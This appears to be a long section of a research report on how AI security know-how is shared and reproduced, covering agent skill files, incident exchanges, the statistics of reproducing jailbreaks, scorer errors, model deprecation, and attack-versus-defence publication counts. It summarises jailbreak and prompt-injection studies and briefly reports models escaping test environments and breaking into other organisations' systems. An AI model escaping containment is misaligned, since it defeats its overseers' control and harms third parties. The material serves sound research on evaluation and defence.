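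Instructions written for AI agents can record working methods as well as attacks. SpecterOps, a security company, has published a collection of these instructions, called "skills", which an agent reads before starting a job. Hopper (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft*, says they cover what to inspect first, which references matter, which steps need a person's approval and how to check the result. An experienced colleague might explain the same things to a new employee. In August 2026 the collection had 79 skills, mostly for ordinary security work such as reviewing code and reverse-engineering programs.

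SpecterOps lets people use AI to draft a skill, but someone who understands the subject must review it and take responsibility for it. Software then checks for broken references, exposed passwords and similar faults. Neither the review nor the software shows whether an agent does better work with a skill than without it, and Hopper gives no such comparison.

He does describe a useful lesson from a colleague, Matthew Nickerson, who had connected an AI model to BloodHound, a program that maps how an intruder could move through a company's network. After a year of use, Nickerson found that giving the model more tools hadn't made it a better analyst. His design improved when he offered fewer tools, with reference material on the subject and prompts that guided the work without trying to teach everything at once. Much of an expert's skill lies in knowing what to ignore, and experts seldom write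 that down because they no longer notice they do it.

An agent may help experts notice what their instructions leave out. It hasn't watched anyone work, so its mistakes can reveal the gaps. At DEF CON 34, Nathan Whitaker presented a poster that AI Village listed as "Compiling Expertise: Turning Tribal Knowledge into Auditable Agents". "Tribal knowledge" means what everyone on a team knows but nobody has recorded. Meta (2026) describes a system outside security that works in a similar way. When an expert corrects the agent, the system turns the correction into a written rule and checks that it hasn't broken anything else. The model itself doesn't change, so people can read what the agent has been told and remove a bad rule.

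Agents may also change the economics that Cowan, David and Foray described. Writing a manual used to take an expert a lot of time, and colleagues might never open it. An agent can use new instructions the same day, and the expert is the first to benefit, so testers have a selfish reason to record what they know, though not necessarily to publish it.

The DEF CON 34 poster *The Collapse of the Skill Barrier* describes a program that David Kuznicki built with AI to solve public security puzzles. The program also records what it tried, what worked and what failed. Few of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept such complete records. Kuznicki then turned the lessons from hundreds of revisions into a skill file for other people's agents.

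In the AI Village archive, Muneeza Azmat and colleagues at Red Hat describe software that extracts rules from a company's written policy and generates tests of whether an agent obeys them. For a customer-service agent, it found 27 risks in one document and produced 31 attack scenarios. This is close to what Cattell wanted, because each test refers to a stated intention. It also shares his plan's weakness, since it can't find rules missing from the written policy.

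### How close tools come to experts

Kuznicki concludes that clear intentions can "collapse the skill barrier". But he also credits defined requirements, strict testing and a lot of patience, and a beginner may have none of these. His program's "high success rate" is hard to interpret, because people often publish solutions to public puzzles and some of the answers may have been in a model's training data.

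Better evidence comes from a study, presented by Justin Lin at DEF CON in 2025, in which human testers and AI agents worked on a large university network. In Bozdemir's account, the agents took 18 minutes to make their first successful attack, compared with 45 for the people. The people wrote clearer reports and found flaws that the agents missed. One tester, who had learned on earlier jobs how filters of a certain type tend to fail, found a flaw in a public website on a hunch. The agent never examined the site closely enough to find it, even after somebody prompted it to look.

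At the same conference, Keane Lucas of Anthropic described entering the company's model, Claude, in seven security competitions. Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in one contest and finished in the top 3% of another, but scored nothing in two elite events. Better instructions, extra tools and running many copies in parallel greatly improved its results. This is some evidence that written know-how helps, though Bozdemir's notes don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the other changes. She concludes that people and agents work best together, a combination HackerOne sells.

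Those results are more than a year old, and agents have improved a lot since. The agent Carlini used to find flaws in Linux, for example, needed hardly any expert guidance. A strong model may therefore need little written advice from practitioners to find flaws in code, and a skill file that helps this year's agents could be unnecessary next year.

All these tests involved ordinary software and networks, but companies are also automating attacks on AI models. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) points readers to an MIT Technology Review article on GPT-Red, which OpenAI built to find weaknesses in language models automatically. Testing whether testers' recorded know-how helps such a system would require running the same agent with and without it, against the same models and with the same number of attempts, and giving skilled people the same task. None of the tool-builders discussed here has published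 that comparison.

An agent that matched the experts would not necessarily make their knowledge public. Its log might contain thousands of attempts and a success, but no better explanation of why the attack worked than the tester who had "potions" instead of tools could give. If the owner kept the log and let others read it, they would at least see the failures too.

### Sharing in private

Companies that won't publish an incident may still tell each other about it. In October 2024, after working with more than 15 companies, MITRE (2024) opened an exchange for incidents involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing it with a group of trusted members. Organisations that submit reports become candidates for membership, so a person without an organisation can contribute but probably can't see other people's reports. MITRE runs a similar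 exchange for aviation safety, where airlines have the same reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes.

Some of this knowledge does reach the public through ATLAS. The same centre at MITRE runs both projects, and Cunningham and Dotter say its members' latest round of work produced more than 20 new case studies. They thank 16 companies, mainly banks, security firms and other large businesses. Microsoft is among them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not. The group is therefore better placed to learn what goes wrong when a bank uses a chatbot than what the leading developers find in their own models.

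Preparing a report for outsiders is slow work. In *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), 18 practitioners at five organisations described how they turn evidence of ordinary cyberattacks into reports that others can use. They did most of it by hand, and only three used language models. Seventeen worried about exposing sensitive information, and ten had trouble matching what they had seen to standard categories such as MITRE's. Researchers have paid little attention to these problems. Of 123 papers on sharing threat information, only 16 dealt with producing reports, while 71 dealt with using them.

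Vasan and colleagues then tried three recent models on the same work. They ran 49 pieces of malicious software in a test environment and replayed five real attacks to get evidence they could check the models' answers against. The models did better than fixed rules at separating signs of an attack from normal activity, but they found only a fraction of those signs and often made claims that the evidence didn't support. When told to put privacy first, the models removed nearly every detail that could identify the victim. They couldn't judge which details a reader needed, which is hard for people too. In a report about an AI system, the model's version and hidden instructions may identify the company, but another tester may be unable to use the report without them.

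Private exchanges are voluntary, so a company can stay silent about its worst incident. In October 2026, 420 scientists called for compulsory reporting of containment failures in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Several organisations had disclosed that their models had got out of poorly secured test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh, want developers to keep models with strong hacking abilities off the internet at first. They also want an international body to set standards for connecting these models more safely and to record every containment failure, with the incidents "eventually" made public.

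Such a register would cover a much narrower subject than ATLAS or AVID. It would include an escape from a test environment but not a jailbreak that someone finds at home. It would also avoid most of Cattell's problem, because everyone involved already knows that the model was supposed to stay in the test environment. The signatories don't say how long "eventually" could be, what a report must contain or who could punish a company that failed to file one.

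## Whether practitioners' findings can be reproduced

People arguing about whether a jailbreak "works" often mix up different questions. When a tester posts a screenshot of a chatbot giving an answer it should have refused, people may ask whether the tester could get that answer again, whether a stranger could get it by following the post, and whether the same input would work on another model or next month. The answers can differ. The tester might repeat the attack reliably while strangers fail because the post leaves out a setting. Or strangers might reproduce it easily until the company updates the model, after which even the tester can't.

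### How a screenshot and a failure can both be honest

Two people can accurately report what they saw and still disagree about whether an attack works when it succeeds only occasionally. If an attack works on 2% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one success to post. Someone else who then tries it 30 times has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing none and reporting that the attack doesn't work.

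Thirty failures in a row are evidence against a 10% success rate, because at that rate they would happen only about 4% of the time. But they are weak evidence against a 2% rate. At 2%, someone trying to reproduce the attack would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and nobody could work out that number from a screenshot.

If an attack works 2% of the time and 100 people each try it once, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 87%, the same as if one tester tried it 100 times. Those who fail have nothing to post, while anyone who succeeds can truthfully report one success in one attempt. Readers would then conclude that the attack nearly always works. To avoid this, a tester who finds a working attack can run the same input another 100 times and report only those runs.

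This arithmetic assumes that every attempt starts in a new conversation and that nobody changes the model between attempts. Attempts within one long conversation aren't independent, because the model's earlier replies affect its later ones.

A useful report would include the number of attempts and successes, and whether each attempt started afresh. It would also include the full input and reply, the exact model version, the date, the settings, whether the tester used an app or a programming interface, and the rule for judging success. CSET also wants most of these details in red-teaming reports.

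Companies that pay for findings may require a much higher success rate than 2%. The rules OpenAI (2026) published in March for its safety bug bounty require a prompt injection that hijacks someone's AI agent to be reproducible at least half the time. This makes reports easy to check, since five attempts would show at least one success 97% of the time. But an attacker who can send a thousand emails doesn't need a reliable attack, because about twenty would work at a 2% success rate. A tester who finds such a flaw may have no reason to write it up, because it wouldn't qualify for a reward.

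### When people disagree about what worked

Some reproductions fail for reasons other than chance. One team had reported that translating forbidden questions into a less common language got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The original paper had shown part of a reply that seemed to begin dangerous instructions. Souly and colleagues read complete replies and found that most were vacuous or incoherent. None of the examples they printed contained anything a person could act on. The two teams may have seen similar output and scored it differently.

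Many early papers counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply didn't contain a common refusal phrase. Souly and colleagues instead asked a language model to score replies. A refusal scored zero, and any other reply got the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it was and one for how convincing. They checked this method against five people's ratings of 1,361 replies. On average, searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 too high, while their method was off by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank jailbreak methods in the opposite order from the human raters.

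One reason they found for this was that jailbreaks that stopped a model from refusing also tended to make its answers worse, so the methods that best avoided refusals were not necessarily the most useful to an attacker. They were testing their own product, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that the product performed well on two datasets, though a newer scorer, JADES, did better.

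The problem remained in October 2026, when Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) published *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tried eight attacks on three small models with public weights, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the results in three ways. One attack was translation, as in the result Souly and colleagues had questioned.

| Way of scoring | Successes for the translation attack, out of 150 | Rate |
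|---|---|---|
| No familiar phrase of refusal | 144 | 96.0% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% |
| A language model following Souly and colleagues' instructions | 4 | 2.7% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies from one model, and 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

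The lowest score may not be the right one. Another attack had a 0% success rate when scored by the classifier but 37.3% when scored by the language model. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't checked their language model's scores against independent human ratings, and they point out that disagreement between two scorers doesn't show which is mistaken. To find out, somebody has to read the replies, which other people can't do when a person posts only "it worked 96% of the time".

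A scorer can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected reported success rate as Tα + F(1 − α), where α is the attack's true success rate, T is the share of real successes the scorer recognises, and F is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. Suppose α is 50% for both models and the scorer judges 80% of each model's replies correctly. If T is 90% and F is 30% for the first model, its reported rate is 60%. If T is 76% and F is 16% for the second, its reported rate is 46%. The scorer's errors alone create this 14-point gap, and more attempts would only make people more confident in it. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report a scorer's errors separately for each model and each attack, which few do.

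### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates can be compared if they estimate the same kind of thing and measure it accurately. They explain the first condition with a medical trial. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than an old drug's three-year survival rate, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Jailbreak researchers often make comparisons like this.

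In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack made 392 attempts at each request and counted as successful if the best reply passed, while the older one produced a single final reply. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of passing, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The new attack may still have been better, but readers can't tell from these figures.

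Readers also can't work out from an average success rate what repeated attempts will achieve. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never complies with the other 80, while another has a 20% chance of complying with each of the 100. Both average 20% on a single attempt. After 50 attempts at every request, the share that has succeeded at least once is still 20% for the first model but almost 100% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made a model's replies more random. The average success rate on a single attempt hardly changed except at the most extreme settings, but more requests went from virtually no chance of success to a small one, and many of those succeeded when repeated.

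They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an old Llama model 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone proposing an attack ought to show that it beats repeating the plain request.

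Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. The first attack originally beat the second by 64% to 32%, but lost by 16% to 66% when they limited both to five replies per request. They also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. When they sent plain requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, the share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the scorer. One author read the replies informally and estimated the share at about 42%.

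A finding doesn't always need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude red teaming that aims only to show that a failure can happen, which is what many practitioners are doing when they post a jailbreak. One success with a trustworthy record is enough to show that, and 30 failed attempts by someone else don't refute it. Readers go wrong when they treat the post as evidence that the attack works reliably or that one company's model is worse than another's.

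### Rebuilding 30 attacks from papers

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether published reports contain enough detail to reproduce an attack. They had AI agents rebuild 30 jailbreaks from research papers. One agent read the paper and wrote a plan, another wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the plan. This took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The agents could also read the original researchers' released code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

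Fang and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. The success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers had reported, a small difference partly because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the reported rate to 20 points above it. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 5.7 points. Three of the gaps in the results table don't match the success rates printed beside them, and correcting them raises this average to 5.9.

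The procedure also favoured high results. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, another agent looked for the cause and revised the program, and Fang and colleagues kept the revision only if it did at least as well. They did not do the same for attacks that beat their published rates. The revisions cut the average shortfall on six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the average for all 30 would have been only about one and a half points below the published rates.

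The worst shortfalls came mostly from details the papers hadn't spelled out, including default values, the exact layout of a prompt and what the program should do when an attempt failed. Five of the six attacks improved once the agent looked for such differences. The sixth didn't, although its main steps already matched the original. Fang and colleagues suspect smaller details, such as how the program formatted messages and how long it allowed replies to be.

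To see how much code helps, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code made a difference of 48.6 points for one complicated attack and about five points for two simpler ones. But they had chosen some of the five because the rebuilt versions had beaten the published rates by the most, so the comparison probably overstates how much code usually matters. Across the main set, the eight attacks without code averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, while the 22 with code averaged 2.0 points above.

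Fang and colleagues chose the 30 only from papers that reported results on one of two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. This made comparison easier but favoured researchers who followed common conventions. When describing the selection, they do not report how many papers qualified or how many attacks, if any, the agents tried and failed to rebuild. If they dropped failures, the agreement would look better than it was.

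Nobody in Collins's study had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, but AI agents got within 12 points of the published rate for all eight attacks that had no code. Much of what looks like tacit knowledge in this field may be ordinary detail that a careful author can write down, as the economists who criticised the idea of tacit knowledge would expect. But the agents have a lot of general programming knowledge, so they may fill gaps that would stop a beginner. Some agents' training data may also have included the older attacks, or other people's versions of them.

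The other reading is that research papers are a poor guide to what happens on forums. A paper usually describes an attack in numbered steps, tests it on many requests and reports a success rate that others can try to match. Forum members may post only one input and the words "still works", which leaves no procedure to rebuild or rate to match. An agent that can rebuild an existing attack also may not have learned how to find a new one.

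Nobody appears to have run a similar test on forum posts. Researchers could collect a few hundred new jailbreaks the day they are posted, run each one a hundred times on the model the poster named, and score the replies by a fixed rule. They would need to do this within hours, before an update could change the model. When Shen and colleagues retested shared jailbreaks after an update, most had nearly stopped working, but that doesn't show whether the posters' claims were accurate at the time.

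Even an accurately rebuilt attack may not work on another model. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models, using the same requests and scorer. On GPT-5.1, one attack succeeded 94% of the time and six never worked. Across the models, one attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Someone who tries a reported jailbreak on a different chatbot is therefore testing a different claim, and a failure there is no reason to doubt the original report.

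### Which model was it?

To reproduce a finding on the same model, other people need to know which model was used. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined all 72 papers on language models and security that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 (73.6%) did not give enough detail to identify the exact model throughout. None of the papers discussed this as a limitation. Since these papers had passed peer review, people posting on Discord are unlikely to do better.

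Evertz and colleagues also measured how much the missing details could affect results. They instructed models to keep a key secret, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each model, using 16 kinds of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the reply, so scoring needed no judgement. The success rate was 4.6% for one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for another, and a report that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have referred to either. Versions of GPT-4o differed much less, by 1% or less in every case.

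A model with public weights can vary too. People often compress these models by storing their numbers less precisely, so that they fit on a cheaper computer. Two distributors offered versions of the same CodeLlama model compressed to 4 bits per number. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time on one and 58% on the other. A tester would have to name the exact file, because "CodeLlama, 4-bit" describes both versions.

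These models are old, and newer ones may vary less, but the gaps are large enough to make a successful reproduction look like a failure. The experiment also compared versions that people could tell apart. When a company changes a hidden instruction or a filter without announcing it, an outsider may have no version number to write down. The best substitute is to record the date and time of each attempt and to run a few fixed test questions before and after it. A sharp change in the answers to those questions probably means that the system has changed too.

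### When the model is gone

Companies eventually switch old models off, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the attack, however good the report is. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027. Fang and colleagues used one or the other as the target for 20 of their 30 comparisons with published rates. GPT-4o was also their usual scorer, including in their comparison of ten models, so researchers will lose both the target and the scorer. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.1, one of the ten, on 1 April.

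Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists two more of the ten, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as already retired. Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted attacks best in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, will be retired on 22 January 2027. Companies that resell these models set their own dates, so some may stay available a little longer. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4o, so a researcher could easily lose access to a model while a paper about it is under review.

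People who test chatbots through an ordinary app lose access to models sooner than people who use the programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, but kept both available through the API. The app may have had its own hidden instructions and filters, so someone who found a jailbreak in ChatGPT in January and retested it on the same model through the API in April may not be testing the same product.

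It can be hard even to establish which model versions are no longer available. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that an official list gave an October 2026 shutdown date for a version of GPT-4 that had already become unavailable in March. Evertz and colleagues had attacked that version, among others. The user also pointed out that the list gave the general name "gpt-4-turbo" without the dated version it stood for.

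A model can also remain available but lose settings that researchers need to repeat a test. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting, which adjusts how random the replies are, from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. Earlier versions of the interface also reject any value except the default on newer models. A researcher may therefore be unable to use the temperature given in somebody else's report.

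### What people could keep

A full log that includes failures is the easiest remedy, and testers control it themselves. Other people could have used one to settle much of the argument over the translation attack without querying GPT-4 again. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked the detail they needed. They also found that researchers often defined success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the code they released.

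Logs can't show whether an attack would work again, and a dishonest tester can invent one.

| What survives | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot | What one reply is supposed to have been | How often it happens |
| A full log | The number of attempts and the scoring | Whether new attempts would give similar results |
| A log and the exact version | Whether a later test used the same model | What would happen on a model that has since gone |
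| The log, the version and a preserved copy of the whole system | Almost everything, by trying again | Whether the attack works on current products |

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) gives similar examples of good practice, including archiving model versions, repeating runs and keeping detailed records of each run. Researchers can do all of this with models whose weights are public, provided they also keep the exact compressed file and the software that ran it. Scorers need the same care. Souly and colleagues released a small scoring model that people can run on their own computers, partly because a company might change a scorer it hosts.

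For commercial models, only the company can preserve the original. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and it has promised to keep the weights of its released models. Outsiders can't use stored weights unless somebody runs them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic's costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps running. The company made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its app and to programmers on request, and it hasn't promised the same for other models.

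Keeping every old model available all the time is probably too much to ask, but a company could load an old model for a few days each year, run inputs that researchers had submitted, and return the full replies. The original filters and hidden instructions would need to be in place. Researchers would have to trust the company to use the right version, though they could help check this by including questions whose earlier answers they had logged. This would cost far less than permanent access and let people check an important finding after the product had been withdrawn.

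## What informal knowledge does to the evidence for AI safety

Safety researchers judge how dangerous AI models are partly from findings that other people choose to share. People who discover attacks post some, sell others and keep the rest to themselves, so a researcher who reads only what they share can overestimate one danger and miss another.

### What people share and what they keep

People share their successes more than their failures, which makes models look easier to break than they are. In the HackAPrompt competition, most submitted prompts worked, although most practice attempts had failed. Entrants had no reason to submit prompts that failed, and forum members have little reason to post them.

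Suppose an attack works on 5% of attempts, and testers post 50% of their successes but 1% of their failures. About 72% of the attempts that readers see will be successes (0.025 ÷ 0.0345), even if every post is accurate. The real posting rates are unknown, because measuring them would require a record of unposted attempts.

Withholding attacks has the opposite effect. Members of one Discord server asked each other to keep their jailbreaks off public sites, and contestants in Gray Swan's private contests sign non-disclosure agreements. These cases show that skilled people withhold attacks, but not how many attacks they withhold.

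The two errors don't cancel out, because they affect different attacks. Anyone can post a simple trick that works on a weak model, while the people with the best attacks on the newest models usually have the most to lose by publishing them. For example, the attacks Gray Swan published from its late 2025 contest had all failed on the models with secret weights.

Companies also keep their defences private, since a detailed description of a filter can help people get around it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) cites a review of ways to steal models that run on people's own devices. The reviewers knew of no industry defences against several kinds of theft. Companies may have had none, or may never have described them. Outsiders can't tell which, so they may think defences are rarer than they are. But a company can also keep quiet about a defence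 because it works badly.

### Counting attack and defence papers

Zhang tried to measure the balance between attack and defence in published AI security research by counting the papers cited in 16 "systematisation of knowledge" reviews, which are long articles that organise what researchers know about a subject. Each cited paper was labelled by its main contribution, and Zhang left out those that were neither mainly attack nor mainly defence. After duplicates were removed, 1,162 papers remained, with 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

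| Where the papers appeared | Attack | Defence | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| Total | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

The four leading security conferences all had more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 3.50. Four leading AI conferences had slightly more defence papers, including NeurIPS, where the ratio was 0.82. Computer vision conferences were an exception among the AI venues, and one of them, ECCV, had 17 attack papers for every defence paper. Someone who reads mainly security conferences will therefore get a more pessimistic picture than someone who reads NeurIPS, even if both read carefully.

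The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. With duplicates counted, the 16 reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One review, about attacks by people who can't see inside a model, cited 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.10. Another, about methods for proving mathematically that a model will resist certain changes to its input, cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Leaving out only that review raises the ratio to 1.92. Still, 12 of the 16 reviews cited more attack papers than defence papers, according to the counts in Zhang's appendix (the main text says 11).

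Zhang also looked at other surveys of AI security and found a higher average ratio of attack papers to defence papers, 2.15 across the 15 surveys for which the paper gives a ratio. But averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defences and another of the same size cites half as many, the ratios average 1.25 even though the totals are equal. Zhang also excluded a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers from the average. The 16 surveys with both counts cite 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers in total, or 1.45 to one. This figure is also rough, because some papers may appear in several surveys, but it is much closer to the first count.

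Surveys of the same subject can also differ. Of two 2026 surveys on jailbreaking language models, one cited 25 attack papers and 31 defence papers, while the other cited 41 attack papers and 8 defence papers. The difference probably comes more from what each survey included than from any change in the field.

Zhang thinks academics reward attacks partly because attacks are easier to prove. A researcher can publish an attack after showing that one system fails under conditions that favour the attacker. Someone proposing a defence has to show that it resists many attacks, including new ones designed to beat it, without making the model much slower or less useful. For example, some attacks reconstruct people's private data from the updates a model makes during training. These attacks often work best when each update uses a single person's example, but reviewers expect a defence to work in more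 realistic conditions. A reader who compares the two kinds of paper may conclude that attackers are winning, even though the two sides have faced different tests.

A good argument for publishing more attacks is that people need to know how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang replies that the gap between attack and defense research should then have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. This reply is persuasive for older subjects, such as small changes to a picture that make a model misidentify it, but less so for AI agents, which can do things their predecessors couldn't. Zhang accepts that some areas may still need more attack research.

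None of these ratios shows what practitioners do. A citation means only that a review writer thought a paper worth mentioning, and recent papers have had less time to be cited. An engineer who blocks a hundred attacks with one filter and the person who gets past it may both publish nothing. Zhang acknowledges that the count describes how reviewers present the field, not everything it produces. Conference programmes, which also lean towards attack, have the same limitation.

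### Asking people in industry

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking practitioners what they know. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals with backgrounds in security, privacy or machine learning. They recruited the professionals through posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a website that connects students with alumni. For the academic side, they surveyed students at Carnegie Mellon University who had tried two practice challenges about corrupting a model's training data. The challenges interested the students in the subject.

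In a study of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that those who had studied or worked in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone showed no clear link with concern. This fits the idea that people who already look for threats teach others to notice them. But the study tested six links, and if none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of finding at least one at the usual significance threshold. Only the link with experience of privacy work passes a stricter threshold that allows for six tests. The article's text contradicts its table on that link, saying that education in privacy mattered and work experience didn't.

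The survey is too small to show what industry believes, and students can't stand in for academic security researchers. It is still useful as a warning, because four professionals identified security weaknesses in a type of image-generating model that only one of the group had worked with. They may have been right, but a researcher who recorded their answers as industry experience would partly be recording what they had read or heard.

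Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed a wider range of studies and found that researchers and practitioners often worry about different things. Most attack research concerned inputs that fool a finished model, while practitioners worried more about corrupted training data and stolen models. Researchers also tended to study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems. In one interview study Appel describes, almost two-thirds of participants rated security as important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned.

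Many of the people in these studies build models but don't test their security. Their views can show which threats developers notice, but are weak evidence about what attackers can do. A policymaker who hears that "practitioners" are unconcerned needs to know which kind of practitioner the researchers asked.

### Interviews and blog posts

Academics readily accept practitioners' opinions when other academics collect them. In 2019, Vahid Garousi and two other software researchers accused their field of a double standard because it accepted interviews with practitioners as evidence but often dismissed their blog posts as unscientific. Wyrich, Kalinowski and colleagues (2026) repeat the charge in *Software Engineering Podcasts* and ask whether podcasts deserve more attention. They found 216 English-language podcasts about making software, 157 of which used only formats with at least two speakers,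 such as interviews and conversations. Practitioners were already giving the kind of interview on podcasts that researchers often struggle to arrange.

Wyrich and colleagues also surveyed software researchers. About 61% of the 67 respondents had listened to such a podcast, but when 59 of them ranked six sources by usefulness for research, podcasts tied for last with social media. Scientific papers ranked first, and blog posts ranked just above podcasts. Wyrich's team recruited partly through their own contacts, and the most often mentioned podcast belonged to one of the paper's authors. The sample was therefore probably friendlier to podcasts than most academics, which makes the low ranking more convincing.

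Some of the respondents' reasons were practical. Twenty-eight said podcasts took too much time and 26 said they were hard to find or reference, while 15 doubted their credibility. Some wanted transcripts with timestamps so readers could check a quotation without listening to the whole episode. Others expected reviewers to reject a podcast as a source, which could harm a paper even if the speaker was right.

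Academics have reasons to prefer their own interviews. A researcher can look for people who disagree with each other and ask follow-up questions, while a podcast host may choose guests who will attract listeners. Nobody selects bloggers, and those who work for a security company may want to frighten potential customers. People can also say things in anonymous interviews that they wouldn't publish under their own names, as when the tester told Ren and colleagues that a boss had hinted the defenders should win.

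Checking is a weaker reason to trust published interviews over blog posts. Interviewers usually compare accounts with each other, but few can confirm that events happened as people describe them. Ren and colleagues, for example, didn't watch anyone attack a model. A blog post with a name, a date and a working example can be easier to check than an anonymous quotation in a journal. When people proposed defences against prompt injection in September 2022, readers of Willison's blog could see others break them within days. For claims about whether a defence works, the blog was better evidence than an interview would have been.

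Wyrich and colleagues summarise criteria that several researchers have proposed for using grey literature. Williams and Rainer would accept a practitioner's blog article as evidence if it is rigorous, relevant, clear and based on experience. Kitchenham and colleagues argue that reviewers should judge the study rather than where it appeared, so an unreviewed report could qualify if it describes rigorous research and stays publicly available for a long time.

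A forum post consisting only of "still works" would fail the test of rigour, even if its writer is experienced. Many careful discussions on Reddit's jailbreak forum would now fail the test of availability because Reddit banned the forum. For security, the criteria should also include what the writer gains if readers believe the claim. One respondent in the podcast study made a similar point, saying that people should consider "what is said and by whom".

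Stricter criteria for selecting sources can't correct for failed attacks that people never post about. Even a thousand well-documented successes don't show how often attacks fail. But a review that excludes grey literature may miss an attack until somebody writes a paper about it.

Academic channels are also under strain. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers that usually haven't been peer reviewed yet, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the cap as a temporary response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little content. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. Researchers who reach the limit could post further findings on blogs, but nobody appears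 to have shown that the cap has led them to do so.

### Private evidence behind public claims

AI companies also ask the public to accept conclusions based on evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that their developers didn't intend. For the newer models, the report bases this partly on experience with earlier ones. Outsiders have used many of those earlier models, but they didn't train them or watch what happened inside the company, so they can't easily judge how well that experience supports the conclusion.

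METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. People who read only the public version would have trusted that monitoring too much. Zhang worried about the opposite error, that unpublished defences make the field look less protected than it is.

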